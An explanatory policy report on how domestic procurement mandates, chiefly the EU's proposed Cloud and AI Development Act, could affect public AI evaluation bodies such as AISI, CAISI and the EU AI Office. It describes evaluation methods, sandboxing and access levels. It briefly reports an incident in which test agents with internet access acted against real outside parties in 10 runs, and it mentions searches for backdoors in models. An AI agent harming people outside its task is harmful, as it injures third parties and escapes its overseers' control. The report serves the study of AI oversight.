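# Domestic procurement mandates and the effectiveness of public AI evaluation bodies

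## What evaluation bodies do and what domestic procurement mandates require

A public AI evaluation body is a government institute or office that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and for safeguards that fail under pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this work since November 2023, at first under the name AI Safety Institute. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union has its AI Office. A domestic procurement mandate is a rule that makes public bodies buy, or favour, computing, cloud services or AI models from their own country or bloc. Evaluation bodies are public bodies that use all three, so such rules might make their testing worse, protect it, or matter less than other limits on it. The effect depends a good deal on what a test requires and who supplies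 it.

An evaluation can offer a snapshot of a model's abilities and weaknesses from a tester with no commercial stake in the result. It is not a safety certificate, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, describes the science as too young for that. A state tester can also draw on national-security knowledge that private firms lack. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the US government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, and CAISI's tasks now include looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

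### One evaluation from start to finish

In its first year, AISI concentrated on testing frontier models, those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and used training compute as a rough predictor of which models would do so. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* also put open-source systems in scope from the beginning, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes testing them where they help to show how capabilities spread. AISI tests models both before and after release. Testing before release gives the developer results while it can still change the model or hold it back.

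For a model that is not yet on the market, the evaluator needs the developer's permission, and the terms vary a lot. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort them into three depths:

- Black-box access lets the tester send prompts and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on custom data.
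- White-box access opens the model's internal states and training signals in full.

These labels can cover different levels of access. In its 2024 post, AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues count that as black-box access, though ordinary customers don't get it. AISI also asks to be able to switch off safeguards, fine-tune the model, and hold regular technical talks with the developer's own testers.

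Time also limits what evaluators can do. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can usually find the obvious problems but cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that broke.

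Much of the work therefore has to happen before evaluators get access to a model. AISI writes its tasks, scoring rules and draft reports in advance, a practice it compares to preregistration in science. The tasks start from a risk model, a detailed account of how an ability could lead to harm. If the worry is a novice attacker, the prompts should read like a novice's. One common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a hidden piece of data in a target computer system. Others are question sets, long sessions with human experts, and studies that compare people using the model with people using only a search engine. In 2024, AISI described a tiered scheme in which automated tests come first and slower human tests, which can take several weeks, follow only where the early results look worrying.

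A model that can write and run code needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the code can run without damaging anything else. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the model itself runs outside the sandbox. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, also runs outside it, receives each command the model produces, and executes it inside the sandbox. Testers can tighten the isolation by limiting the model's tools, hardening the host machine, and restricting the network.

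The third of these failed AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, but the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. No agent broke out of its sandbox. The weak points were the open internet access and the lack of live monitoring.

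Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers vary the prompts and settings, fine-tune the model, try to defeat its safeguards, and build scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools or queries it repeatedly. They can also let it work for longer, which matters a great deal for AI agents. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, that a leading model completes with 80% probability. The estimate was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. An earlier study with the security firm Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also found evidence that more computing improves performance. A test that stops while the score is still rising gives only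 a lower bound on what the model can do. Newer models gain more from extra computing, so a body with a small budget will underrate the newest models most.

Grading is easy when the task is to find a flag. Free-text answers need a judge, either a human expert or, much more cheaply, another language model using a rubric written by experts. AISI checks these automatic graders against human scores. Even a correct pass rate can mislead, because a model may fail after refusing the task or after a tool breaks, and neither failure is much evidence of its ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a search through 6,390 test records for such faults.

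The last step is reporting, and only some of it is public. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national-security partners and foreign counterparts among those who receive findings. Some of this work is a continuing exchange. AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which helped AISI and CAISI find weaknesses for the companies to fix.

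### What an evaluator has to obtain

In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, an open guide to the technical systems behind its tests. The Playbook divides these systems into five layers, which make a convenient list of what an evaluation body might need to buy.

Evaluate is the testing software, which sets tasks, runs them in a repeatable way and scores the results. Isolate provides containment matched to the risk of the work. Connect handles researchers' calls to companies' models, so that the organisation can audit the calls and control their cost. Run gives researchers a working platform with a machine, data and ordinary computing. Scale provides supercomputer-sized computing for hosting the largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

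Some of this, including Inspect, is free to license. AISI's *Extensions* page shows that Inspect can work with hosted or local models and with local or cloud sandboxes, so the framework does not tie its user to one supplier. The user still depends on suppliers for machines and models, and heavily so at the Scale layer. A model too large for one server has to run across several, and *Distributed inference*, a guide for users of Isambard, Britain's public AI supercomputer, explains how to do this. One program answers the requests while another, running on every machine in the group, handles the traffic between them. New versions of the first program come out every two weeks, so the work also requires staff who can keep up.

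Two inputs, skilled people and the developer's consent, fall outside the five layers. The Connect layer manages calls to a model provider, but the provider must still be willing to accept them.

### Location, control and origin

People use "domestic" and "sovereign" loosely to describe several different requirements. A location requirement means that data and machines must be inside the territory, whoever owns the supplier. A control requirement excludes suppliers controlled by foreign owners. An origin requirement means that the product itself, such as a chip or an AI model, must come from domestic developers or makers.

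For a British buyer, an American cloud company with a data centre in London meets a location requirement but fails a control requirement. A British company using American-designed chips in the same building would meet both but fail an origin requirement for chips. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, describe computing as a stack of hardware, software and physical infrastructure, so a purchase can be domestic at one level and foreign at another. They make a similar point about government vouchers for commercial cloud services, which widen access to computing but leave the dependence on foreign supply chains unchanged. "Sovereign" can also mean something other than domestic location, control or origin. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* emphasises open-source software and open standards, which let the operator adopt new technology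 without rebuilding the whole platform.

Procurement rules with the same content can differ in strictness. A hard mandate excludes any bid that fails the test, unless the rule contains a derogation (a conditional exception). A scoring preference only gives domestic bids an advantage. If a tender awards 10 of its 100 points for domestic supply, a foreign bidder who leads by more than 10 points on price and quality still wins. An evaluation body with unusual technical needs could often buy what it needs under a preference when a hard mandate would prevent it. Rules can also be graded, as in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which has four levels of independence from foreign control.

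The table below pairs each of the three requirements with each of the five layers. The entries are possibilities that follow from what each layer does. The table does not show whether any actual law creates them.

| Layer | A location requirement could affect | A control requirement could affect | An origin requirement could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | where test data and grading models sit | grading services from foreign-owned firms | foreign-made grading models and test software |
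| Isolate | where the sandbox machines stand | sandboxes on a foreign-owned cloud | chips and virtual-machine software |
| Connect | prompts that cross the border on the way to a developer | contracts with foreign-owned developers | calls to any foreign-made model |
| Run | storage and researchers' working machines | the general cloud provider | hardware and office software |
| Scale | the site of the large cluster | the company that operates it | its chips, and the open-weight models on it |

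### Why domestic computing does not bring a closed model home

The Connect row is the difficult one because a closed model runs only where its developer allows, normally on servers the developer owns or rents. During a test, the evaluator's software sends a prompt over the network, and the developer's machines do the computing and return an answer. If the answer contains a command, the evaluator's software executes it in the sandbox and sends the result back as the next prompt. This can repeat, perhaps for millions of tokens. A government that buys a large domestic cluster can move the sandbox, the logs and the automatic graders onto it, but the model stays on the servers where it already runs.

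Developers have a reason to keep things this way, since whoever holds a copy of the parameters holds the product. Hurel and colleagues list model theft among seven kinds of security risk that come with outside access. (Google supported their work, which concerns private rather than government evaluators, but the parameters are equally valuable in both cases.) Deep access does not require handing over the parameters, either. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer even white-box methods through a controlled interface while the parameters remain on its servers, or can invite the evaluators to its own premises. A developer may also agree to run its model in a data centre inside the evaluator's country. That would satisfy a location requirement but not a control or origin requirement, and the developer would still decide whether to do it.

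A location requirement could therefore prevent an evaluation body from testing a closed model. If it covers test data and allows no exceptions, sending any prompt to a server abroad violates the requirement, so the body has to persuade the developer to host the model locally or give up the test.

With open-weight models, by contrast, the evaluator can download the parameters, run them on any sufficiently large machine and inspect the internals without asking anyone. Domestic computing then directly affects what a body can test, because the size of the available cluster limits its work.

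### Test objects and instruments

In an evaluation, an AI model can be either the test object or an instrument. The test object is the model that evaluators are examining. An instrument is a model or program that they use to run, attack or grade the test, such as a language model that marks free-text answers or a coding assistant that helps write the tasks.

A rule against foreign models affects evaluators' instruments and their test objects differently. Evaluators can replace a foreign instrument with a domestic one. They may lose accuracy, as well as comparability with earlier results, since a new grader can shift the scores, but they can measure these losses by running both graders on the same answers. They can't replace a foreign test object, because a government that tests a domestic model learns nothing about the foreign model its citizens and adversaries are using.

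Evaluation bodies deliberately test foreign models. AISI's publications for July 2026 include a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Another study that month found that two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were roughly level with closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. An origin requirement that barred Chinese models from all government computers, with no exception for testing, would have blocked that work at CAISI. A requirement that covered only tools for everyday office use would not have affected the tests. Whether a mandate blocks testing may depend on whether its drafters wrote "use" or "procure", and whether they considered evaluators at all.

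The same model can be a test object in one project and a grader in the next, so a body complying with a rule on instruments has to track what it uses each model for, as well as which models it uses.

### How to tell whether an evaluation body is effective

Nobody can directly observe how many disasters an evaluation body has prevented, but six other things are at least partly observable, and a procurement rule could plausibly change any of them.

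- Which models the body tests, and when. A body that reaches every leading model before release is doing better than one that sees half of them a month later. Counts alone say less: AISI had assessed 30 models by 2025, and the figure does not show which important ones it missed.
- Depth of access. This covers the black-box to white-box scale, the presence or absence of safeguards during the test, the information the developer shares, and the number of days.
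- Strength of elicitation. The useful evidence is the computing budget and whether scores had stopped rising when it ran out. A larger budget is not always better. In a note on metrics, METR (2026), a private evaluator, accepts a plain score where extra spending barely changes the result, and AISI found just that on a health benchmark, where every model levelled off within its usual budget.
- Reproducibility, or whether someone else could repeat the test and get the same answer. After joint exercises with other countries' institutes, AISI repeated the warning that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Hosting matters too. ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, runs models on its own machines partly because commercial vendors can change theirs without notice.
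- Findings that led to fixes. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users to develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. This is the measure closest to actual safety, but the number depends on how leaky the model was as well as on how good the testers were.
- Independence. The body should be able to choose its own tests, keep them from the developer's view, and publish an unwelcome result without losing access or computing.

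Improving one of these measures can worsen another. A body that tests only open-weight models on a state-owned cluster would score well on reproducibility and independence from developers, but it would miss most frontier models. A body that tests closed models through their developers' servers can cover frontier models, but the developers could learn what the test contains from its prompts. In 2024 AISI raised the idea of guarantees that developers would not log its prompts. Such guarantees require agreements with developers, which buying domestic hardware does not provide.

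## Three views: require domestic supply, exempt evaluators, or set rules by sensitivity

Hardly anyone has publicly debated procurement rules specifically for AI evaluation bodies. The current debate is about government purchasing as a whole, and much of it concerns the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the European Commission introduced in June 2026 and which is still a proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on the bill, reports support from several EU stakeholders and opposition mostly from outside the EU, where critics call it discriminatory.

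These arguments don't always apply to evaluators, because evaluators are unusual customers. They spend little, and their most important supplier is often the company whose model they are testing. An evaluator with bad tools may also report that a model looks safe without noticing the problem, whereas staff in an ordinary office complain when their software is bad.

One view is that evaluators should buy from domestic suppliers, as other public bodies would have to. Another is that they should buy whatever works best, wherever it comes from. A third is to require domestic supply only for sensitive work and bargain with foreign governments and companies for the rest.

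### Require domestic supply

According to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed flat since. The Commission warns that foreign laws may oblige these companies to hand over data and that a decision taken abroad may interrupt the service. In slides from the year before, the European Commission (2025) also listed lock-in and a lack of access to the latest technologies. These concerns are about the public sector and the economy at large, but it is easy to infer that they apply to evaluators too, because an evaluator holds secrets and can't postpone a test when a developer has given it less than a week with a model.

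The US government has already restricted access to the most advanced AI and asked American labs to hold new models back from AISI. *Locked in*, a digital-sovereignty agenda from the British think tank IPPR, treats both as reasons for urgency. But the US withheld models, not cloud space, so these events show that dependence is dangerous without showing that a domestic cloud would remove the danger. IPPR also concedes that nobody is very clear about how much control a country can achieve.

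Dependence also limits what a government may inspect. Turobov (2025) makes this argument most fully in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, a post for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge. Turobov writes that a government that can use AI only under one vendor's terms has "rented access, on terms that can be revised by decisions made elsewhere". Public services use proprietary systems for tasks such as assessing welfare claims and deciding which patients to see first. To check such a system for bias, accuracy or legal compliance, the government needs the model's weights (its trained parameters), its training data and the logic of its decisions. At present it gets these only if the vendor agrees. A state that controls the underlying data and infrastructure can require transparency through contracts and regulation. Turobov calls this audit authority and lists it first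 among five levers that such a state gains. The others are jurisdiction over sensitive data, the freedom to switch suppliers, a say in international standards, and the ability to combine domestic and foreign products on its own terms.

Turobov explicitly limits the argument to the hundreds of systems already used in hospitals, welfare offices and councils, and mentions AISI's frontier testing only to distinguish it. Parts of the argument are weaker when applied to AISI. A hospital can refuse to pay for a triage system it isn't allowed to inspect. AISI usually isn't buying the model it tests, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company share one. A government could use its other spending as leverage by telling a developer that departments will buy its products only if AISI is allowed to test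 them properly. But that works only while the developer values the government's business, and Turobov's main proposal would reserve a growing share of non-defence AI purchasing for firms owned and based in Britain.

Another proposal in the post suits evaluators better. Turobov wants Britain to lead a coalition of middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and Singapore, whose members would recognise each other's safety assessments and share testing facilities. It would be harder for a developer to refuse several governments than one.

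The best argument for the first view probably comes from people who want far more computing capacity in Europe. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), from the policy non-profit The Future Society, maps their claims without endorsing them. These advocates argue that auditors need more than black-box access to catch serious risks, but developers routinely refuse deeper access because they fear for their trade secrets and weights. They propose a secure enclave, a fenced-off group of machines where auditors can examine a model while its weights stay inside a perimeter the developer trusts. The hardware provides evidence of which software it is running (called attestation). The system also commits to a compact record of the model's internal activity, so that an auditor can verify that an answer came from the model and settings the developer named. This checking adds roughly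 1% to the computing. The enclave would plausibly need only tens to low hundreds of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so a government would not need a giant data centre to have one.

This at least explains how domestic machines could let an evaluator examine a closed model more deeply. Shamir and Negele (2025) similarly argue in *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that monitoring and audit mechanisms built into hardware are more feasible where European authorities have physical and legal access to the machines. The developer still has to agree, however, and The Future Society warns that foreign firms, or the governments that license them, may keep their best weights out of Europe if security there isn't good enough. The machines also don't have to be European-owned. If an American company already runs its model in its own data centre in Frankfurt, asking it to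 add an enclave there is a much smaller request than asking it to ship the weights to a government building. The enclave is therefore a much stronger argument for requiring that the machines be in Europe than for requiring that Europeans control them.

Some reasons for a mandate have little to do with any single buyer. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) warns that public spending on foreign AI services entrenches the dependence that a sovereign strategy should reduce. Supporters hope that if governments buy at home for long enough, domestic suppliers will improve until buying from them is no longer a disadvantage. Evaluation bodies can contribute almost nothing to this because their orders are too small to build an industry. A supporter could reply that every public body with a special need will say the same.

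People who want more domestic supply also disagree about CADA. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) reports that France and 25 heads of European cloud companies pressed the Commission to reserve shares of public purchasing for European providers and to exclude any provider exposed to extraterritorial law. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion judges that the draft is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. If Irion is right, CADA may have little effect on evaluators.

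For evaluators, then, the case for a mandate rests on four premises:

- A foreign supplier or its government might withdraw something that a test cannot do without, and a domestic supplier would keep the test going.
- Test questions, results and developers' confidential information are safer with domestic suppliers.
- Control over the machines lets an evaluator look further into models, or report on them more freely.
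- Domestic supply is good enough for the work, or soon will be.

The last of these gets the least attention from the view's supporters, and the Commission's memorandum makes it look doubtful for now. The memorandum describes a shortage of data centres that forces European companies to send critical work through very large foreign cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. The Commission aims to triple EU capacity in five to seven years, which is too late for someone who has to test a model next spring.

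### Let evaluators buy the best available

Those who come closest to arguing that evaluators should be exempt write about cloud customers in general and do not mention evaluation bodies. They mostly want the restrictions removed for everyone, so an exemption for evaluators is an inference from their arguments.

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects most bluntly. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) sets out its complaint that the Commission would exclude suppliers because of where they are headquartered and how they are organised, leaving users with far fewer products to choose from. Mitchell Rutledge, the association's policy manager, asks legislators to "replace origin-based exclusions with verifiable technical security criteria". The association represents an industry whose largest firms could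 lose contracts under CADA, which is a reason to trust its forecasts less. Its suggestion still deserves an answer, because a government worried that a supplier could read the data could check whether that is possible.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument from the seller's side. It concedes that foreign fears of American access and "kill switches" may be overblown, but advises Washington to address them with privacy-enhancing technology because assurances won't be enough. It says American cloud companies already offer mature tools for this. Such tools can do a lot to protect secrecy, since a customer who alone holds the encryption keys has much less need to trust the supplier. But they don't protect against withdrawal, because the supplier can still shut off its servers.

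Evaluators have their own reason to want the best tools, because their errors mostly understate what a model can do. Slower machines, a weaker attacking model and a smaller token budget all lower a model's score, and a low score for a dangerous ability is reassuring. AISI's low-budget estimate for cyber tasks was a seventh of its high-budget one, and a minister who saw only the low estimate might well have been less concerned.

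Most of these bodies have small budgets. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) puts AISI's budget at £66 million a year (A$132 million), its Canadian counterpart's at C$10 million (A$11 million), and the Australian AI Safety Institute's at A$7.5 million. If domestic suppliers charge more, the smaller bodies have very little room to absorb the increase. The European Commission expects public authorities to recover the costs of complying with CADA through cheaper IT systems and quicker procurement, but this may be more plausible for a ministry's email than for a small office with unusual needs.

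The small budgets also support exempting evaluators, because a domestic cloud industry would lose almost no revenue. Someone could favor requiring domestic supply for government as a whole and still think the EU AI Office should be free to rent from Amazon. This position seems stronger than CCIA's because it doesn't require anyone to give up on European suppliers.

Sources disagree about how much better the best foreign tools are. The International Center for Law & Economics says that the gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives is widening. The AI Security Institute's measurements suggest that it is narrowing, at least for cyber abilities, where open Chinese models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An evaluator may not lose much by using such models on its own machines to grade answers or write test code. In Britain or the EU, however,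 these models would fail an origin requirement just as American ones would, even if they met a location requirement.

Tony Blair warns in the foreword to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), a report from his institute, that "sovereignty must not become an excuse for avoiding frontier AI". He is writing about countries, which he thinks become dependent on others by failing to use the best systems. An evaluator that doesn't know what the best systems can do is in a similar position, and so is the government it advises.

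The case for an exemption holds only if domestic rules would apply to evaluators, and if the best tools are foreign and better by enough to change a test result. Technical safeguards must also protect secrets about as well as domestic ownership does, and a supply cut-off must be either unlikely or something that buying at home wouldn't have prevented. An exemption doesn't reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, so an exempt evaluator could still buy from one that might later stop selling to it. Its preferred cloud may also belong to a company whose model it is testing, such as Google.

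### Set rules by sensitivity and bargain for the rest

Merchant, writing for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that Australia could not supply itself with AI. Only the United States and China build frontier models, and security concerns rule out China for the most important uses. Merchant cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for developing frontier AI. The most detailed Australian plan for domestic AI would spend A$4.5–5 billion. The resulting model would be too weak to replace frontier models if the United States cut off access, and more expensive than importing if it didn't. Australian-owned data centres would still run on American-designed chips, so the country would depend on a chip company instead of a cloud company.

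Merchant therefore recommends "managed dependence". For most computing, Australia should use whatever makes economic sense, whether domestic or American, but for sensitive work it should insist on secure machines inside Australia. Meanwhile, it should negotiate for models as capable as those Americans can use at home, and for a reliable American supply of computing on Australian soil for the sensitive work. It would negotiate with the US government, the leading labs, and the data-centre companies, which want Australian land, energy and planning approval.

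"Domestic" in this plan mostly means location. Australia's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, which the government expects to be running in 2027, will be in Australia, but Amazon will operate it. Merchant worries that there is no second platform at that classification, but wants better terms from American suppliers and does not propose replacing them. Turobov would call the same arrangement rented access. The two views therefore differ even on the most secret work.

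Merchant argues that the Americans will keep such a bargain only if Australia supplies things that are critical, scarce and hard to replace, because "a signed agreement is only as durable as the interest sustaining it". The candidates are processed minerals, sites for training American models, and AI evaluation, which few other works in this literature address directly. Classified testing by a government that Washington trusts is still scarce, although ordinary testing skill no longer is, since ten governments belong to the international network of evaluation bodies and private firms also sell testing. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and its signals-intelligence agency has a ten-year, A$9.9 billion cyber programme whose skills resemble those that cyber evaluations require. Merchant would confine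 the Australian AI Safety Institute to national-security evaluations and have Australia convene joint Five Eyes tests of major open models.

Here the evaluator is part of what the country offers in the bargain. This could compromise its independence, because an evaluator whose government values it for being useful to Washington has a reason to hesitate before publishing bad news about an American model. Merchant also rules out threats, because a close ally that withheld an asset would destroy the trust that makes the asset valuable. If the terms get worse, Australia can do little except point to the political cost of breaking a public commitment.

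Britain has already tried much of this. It has a far larger evaluation budget than Australia, memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a partnership with the US government that, according to CEPA, rests on its membership of the Five Eyes. Yet in September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. Britain may have bargained badly, or with the wrong assets, but the reports are a problem for anyone who relies on goodwill between allies.

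Shamir and Negele want the EU to acquire harder leverage, which they call "strategic indispensability". Their submission to the Commission, made eleven months before CADA appeared, puts the EU's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at 4.8%, against 74.4% for the United States and 14.1% for China, though the underlying data cover only 10–20% of such machines. They suggest aiming for 15% of global AI computing by 2030, which would give the EU something to trade for access to chips and future models. Foreign-owned data centres count too, because chips on European soil come at least partly under European law, though American export rules may complicate that. Shamir and Negele don't expect the added capacity to make Europe self-sufficient, since the chips would still be American, and they deny that moving data centres to Europe is enough.

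They are writing about European industry and security, did no original research for the submission, and offer their advice as tentative. The Future Society lists the central assumption, that hosting computers gives leverage, among its open questions, and asks whether the EU could act as one party in such a negotiation. Evaluators also need testing access, which commercial access does not guarantee. A company may sell its finished model to every ministry in Europe but refuse to give the AI Office a version without safeguards three weeks before launch. European negotiators would have to ask for testing access separately, and perhaps give up something else to get it.

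Song and colleagues suggest that governments decide what to keep domestic by choosing among three postures for each layer of AI technology. A government can control a system through ownership or legal authority, steer it through regulation, purchasing and standards, or depend on a foreign supplier, preferably on negotiated terms. They advise governments to work out which functions they absolutely must perform domestically, such as health care, national security and public administration, and how much computing those would take. For an evaluation body, this would most naturally mean controlling the sandboxes and unpublished test questions, steering others toward common methods, and depending on developers for closed models.

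An actual evaluation doesn't divide neatly by sensitivity. In a test for biological-weapons knowledge, the prompts may be the most sensitive material the evaluator has, and a rule that kept them in the country would usually rule out testing a closed model. The third view therefore needs both sorting by sensitivity and a bargain, because sorting alone could leave an evaluator worse off than a crude rule with a generous exception.

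CADA also ties its requirements to risk, so the Commission partly shares this view. It disagrees with CCIA mainly about the upper levels, which Peters describes as closed to international suppliers.

As applied to evaluators, the third view assumes that:

- somebody can sort the work by sensitivity beforehand, and testers can follow the sorting when a real test mixes the categories;
- the country has something that the United States or its companies want, and will spend some of it on testing access;
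- the other side keeps the agreement when it becomes inconvenient;
- enough secure domestic capacity exists for the sensitive part.

### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much money or accuracy to give up for independence. But a lot of it is about facts, and answering the following questions would reduce it.

1. Do existing and proposed mandates bind evaluators at all? If they exempt research and security work, or cover only everyday office tools, evaluators already have most of what the second view wants, and the first view has much less in force than its supporters might suppose.
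2. Does domestic computing limit what a body can measure? The second view says that it does, and that the loss is hard to see from outside. The first can accept a temporary loss but not a lasting one. The third needs adequate domestic capacity only for sensitive work, so the amount matters: a few hundred GPUs may be enough for an enclave and far too few for other tests.
3. Does procurement affect access to frontier models? Supporters of the first view expect control of infrastructure to bring audit rights, and supporters of the third expect hosting and alliances to bring agreements. Developers and their governments may be deciding on other grounds entirely, in which case neither policy would do much about access.
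4. Are domestic or approved models and software good enough as tools? A lag of several months sounds serious for a test object. For a program that marks answers against a rubric it may make no difference.
5. Does domestic supply make evaluation more secure and more independent? The first view needs domestic ownership to protect secrets better than encryption and other technical safeguards on a foreign cloud. It also needs a domestic supplier, or the government behind it, to put less pressure on the evaluator than a foreign one would.
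6. Do the rules narrow the pool of staff and contractors? Turobov expects a reserved market to keep talented people in the country. AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, already recruits top technical people on less than private-sector pay, and it might find that harder if the job also came with worse tools.
7. Have evaluation bodies in countries with different rules done better or worse? This would be the most direct evidence, but it is also hard to read. Britain spends about 18 times as much on its institute as Australia does, and a gap that large could easily hide the effect of any purchasing rule.

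## Which mandates exist and whether they bind evaluators

Of the EU, France, the United States and Britain, only France clearly has a general law in force requiring public bodies to use protected cloud services, and it covers only sensitive data. The EU is considering a much broader bill. The United States has stated a preference for American AI, and Britain has mostly spent money. The drafters of these measures don't seem to have had AI evaluators in mind, so whether a rule covers an evaluator tends to depend on legal details, such as which ministry the evaluator belongs to or whether testing a model counts as buying it.

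### The EU bill

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) has no legal force yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. The Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must both agree to it. So far the Parliament has only a draft report, which Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) covered on 11 November. According to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*, an association of telecoms companies likes the draft's general direction but is wary of extending mandatory sovereignty requirements to private companies that run critical services. The Parliament may therefore widen the bill to cover such companies, but that would not affect a public evaluator.

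Even if the act is adopted, evaluators would have time to prepare. It would apply one year after entering into force, and public bodies would have that year to assess their risks. They would then have up to 12 months to move to another cloud if the assessment required it. If the act entered into force in July 2027, for example, an evaluator could still be on its old cloud in the summer of 2029.

The bill would cover the AI Office because the office is part of the Commission. It applies to "Union entities" (the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies) as well as national public bodies. The law firm Eubelius, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, points out that the bill has no minimum contract value, which is unusual in EU procurement law. An evaluator renting a few GPUs for a month would therefore face the same rule as a ministry making a large purchase.

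### What the four levels require

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria for the bill's four grades of cloud service, and each grade adds to the criteria of the one below.

| Union assurance level | Location | Foreign control of the provider | Staff | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider has its legal seat in the EU; machines and data are in the EU unless the customer explicitly requires otherwise | Allowed | Outside support allowed, with safeguards | Provider assesses itself |
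| 2 | Subcontractors also have their seat in the EU; staff and support are there too | Allowed if the provider shows that its foreign owner cannot read data, disrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions | EU citizens available if the customer needs them | Independent audit, with a yearly review |
| 3 | As level 2 | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country | EU citizens | As level 2 |
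| 4 | As level 2, and customers can no longer send sensitive data abroad | Barred without exception; no foreign control over the software's development either | EU citizens | As level 2, with a stricter cybersecurity certificate |

Level 1 is mostly a location requirement, and an American company can meet it through a European subsidiary with European data centres. It also requires a foreign-owned provider to guarantee that its owner's country doesn't make companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so this criterion will probably exclude Chinese-owned clouds but not American ones.

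The bill's practical effect is hardest to predict at level 2, where it will depend on auditors' opinions. A foreign-owned provider can qualify only if it shows that neither its owner nor the government its owner answers to can get at the data or interrupt the service. In the bill's preamble, the European Commission writes that the "sovereign" versions of existing cloud services don't solve these problems. If auditors agree, American companies will fail at level 2. Irion and Zuzanna Warso, who doubt that the bill will change much, point out that it treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security, so a company that adds enough safeguards can keep its customers.

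At level 3, foreign control normally disqualifies a provider. The Commission can exempt a whole country if it meets six conditions. For example, the country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service, and none that stop the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology. The United States would have trouble meeting the latter requirement because it has already restricted access to its most advanced AI. A country with weaker export controls and an open cloud market might qualify.

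The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so a European company can run a level 4 cloud on American-designed chips. If the criteria excluded those chips, evaluators would have very little to run large models on. Only level 4 comes close to an origin requirement, and only for the software that makes up the service.

The levels also grade the cloud service, not the models a customer loads onto it. An evaluator could download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on a level 4 cloud without breaking any of the criteria. No provision on the assurance levels prohibits a public body from buying a model because it is American or Chinese. CADA therefore hardly affects which open-weight models an evaluator may test, though it does affect which cloud services it may rent to test them.

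### Who would choose the level for the AI Office

Level 1 is the minimum for every public body. A body needs level 2, 3 or 4 only if a risk assessment finds that its work helps to preserve "public order" in certain fields, including national security, law enforcement and a list of critical sectors. The assessors must consider how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign country obtained them or if the service stopped.

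Cloud contracts are subject to a "public order" test because of an exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. The EU has promised in that agreement to keep many public contracts open to foreign suppliers, but the Commission relies on the exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, order or safety. An openly protectionist rule would be much harder to defend.

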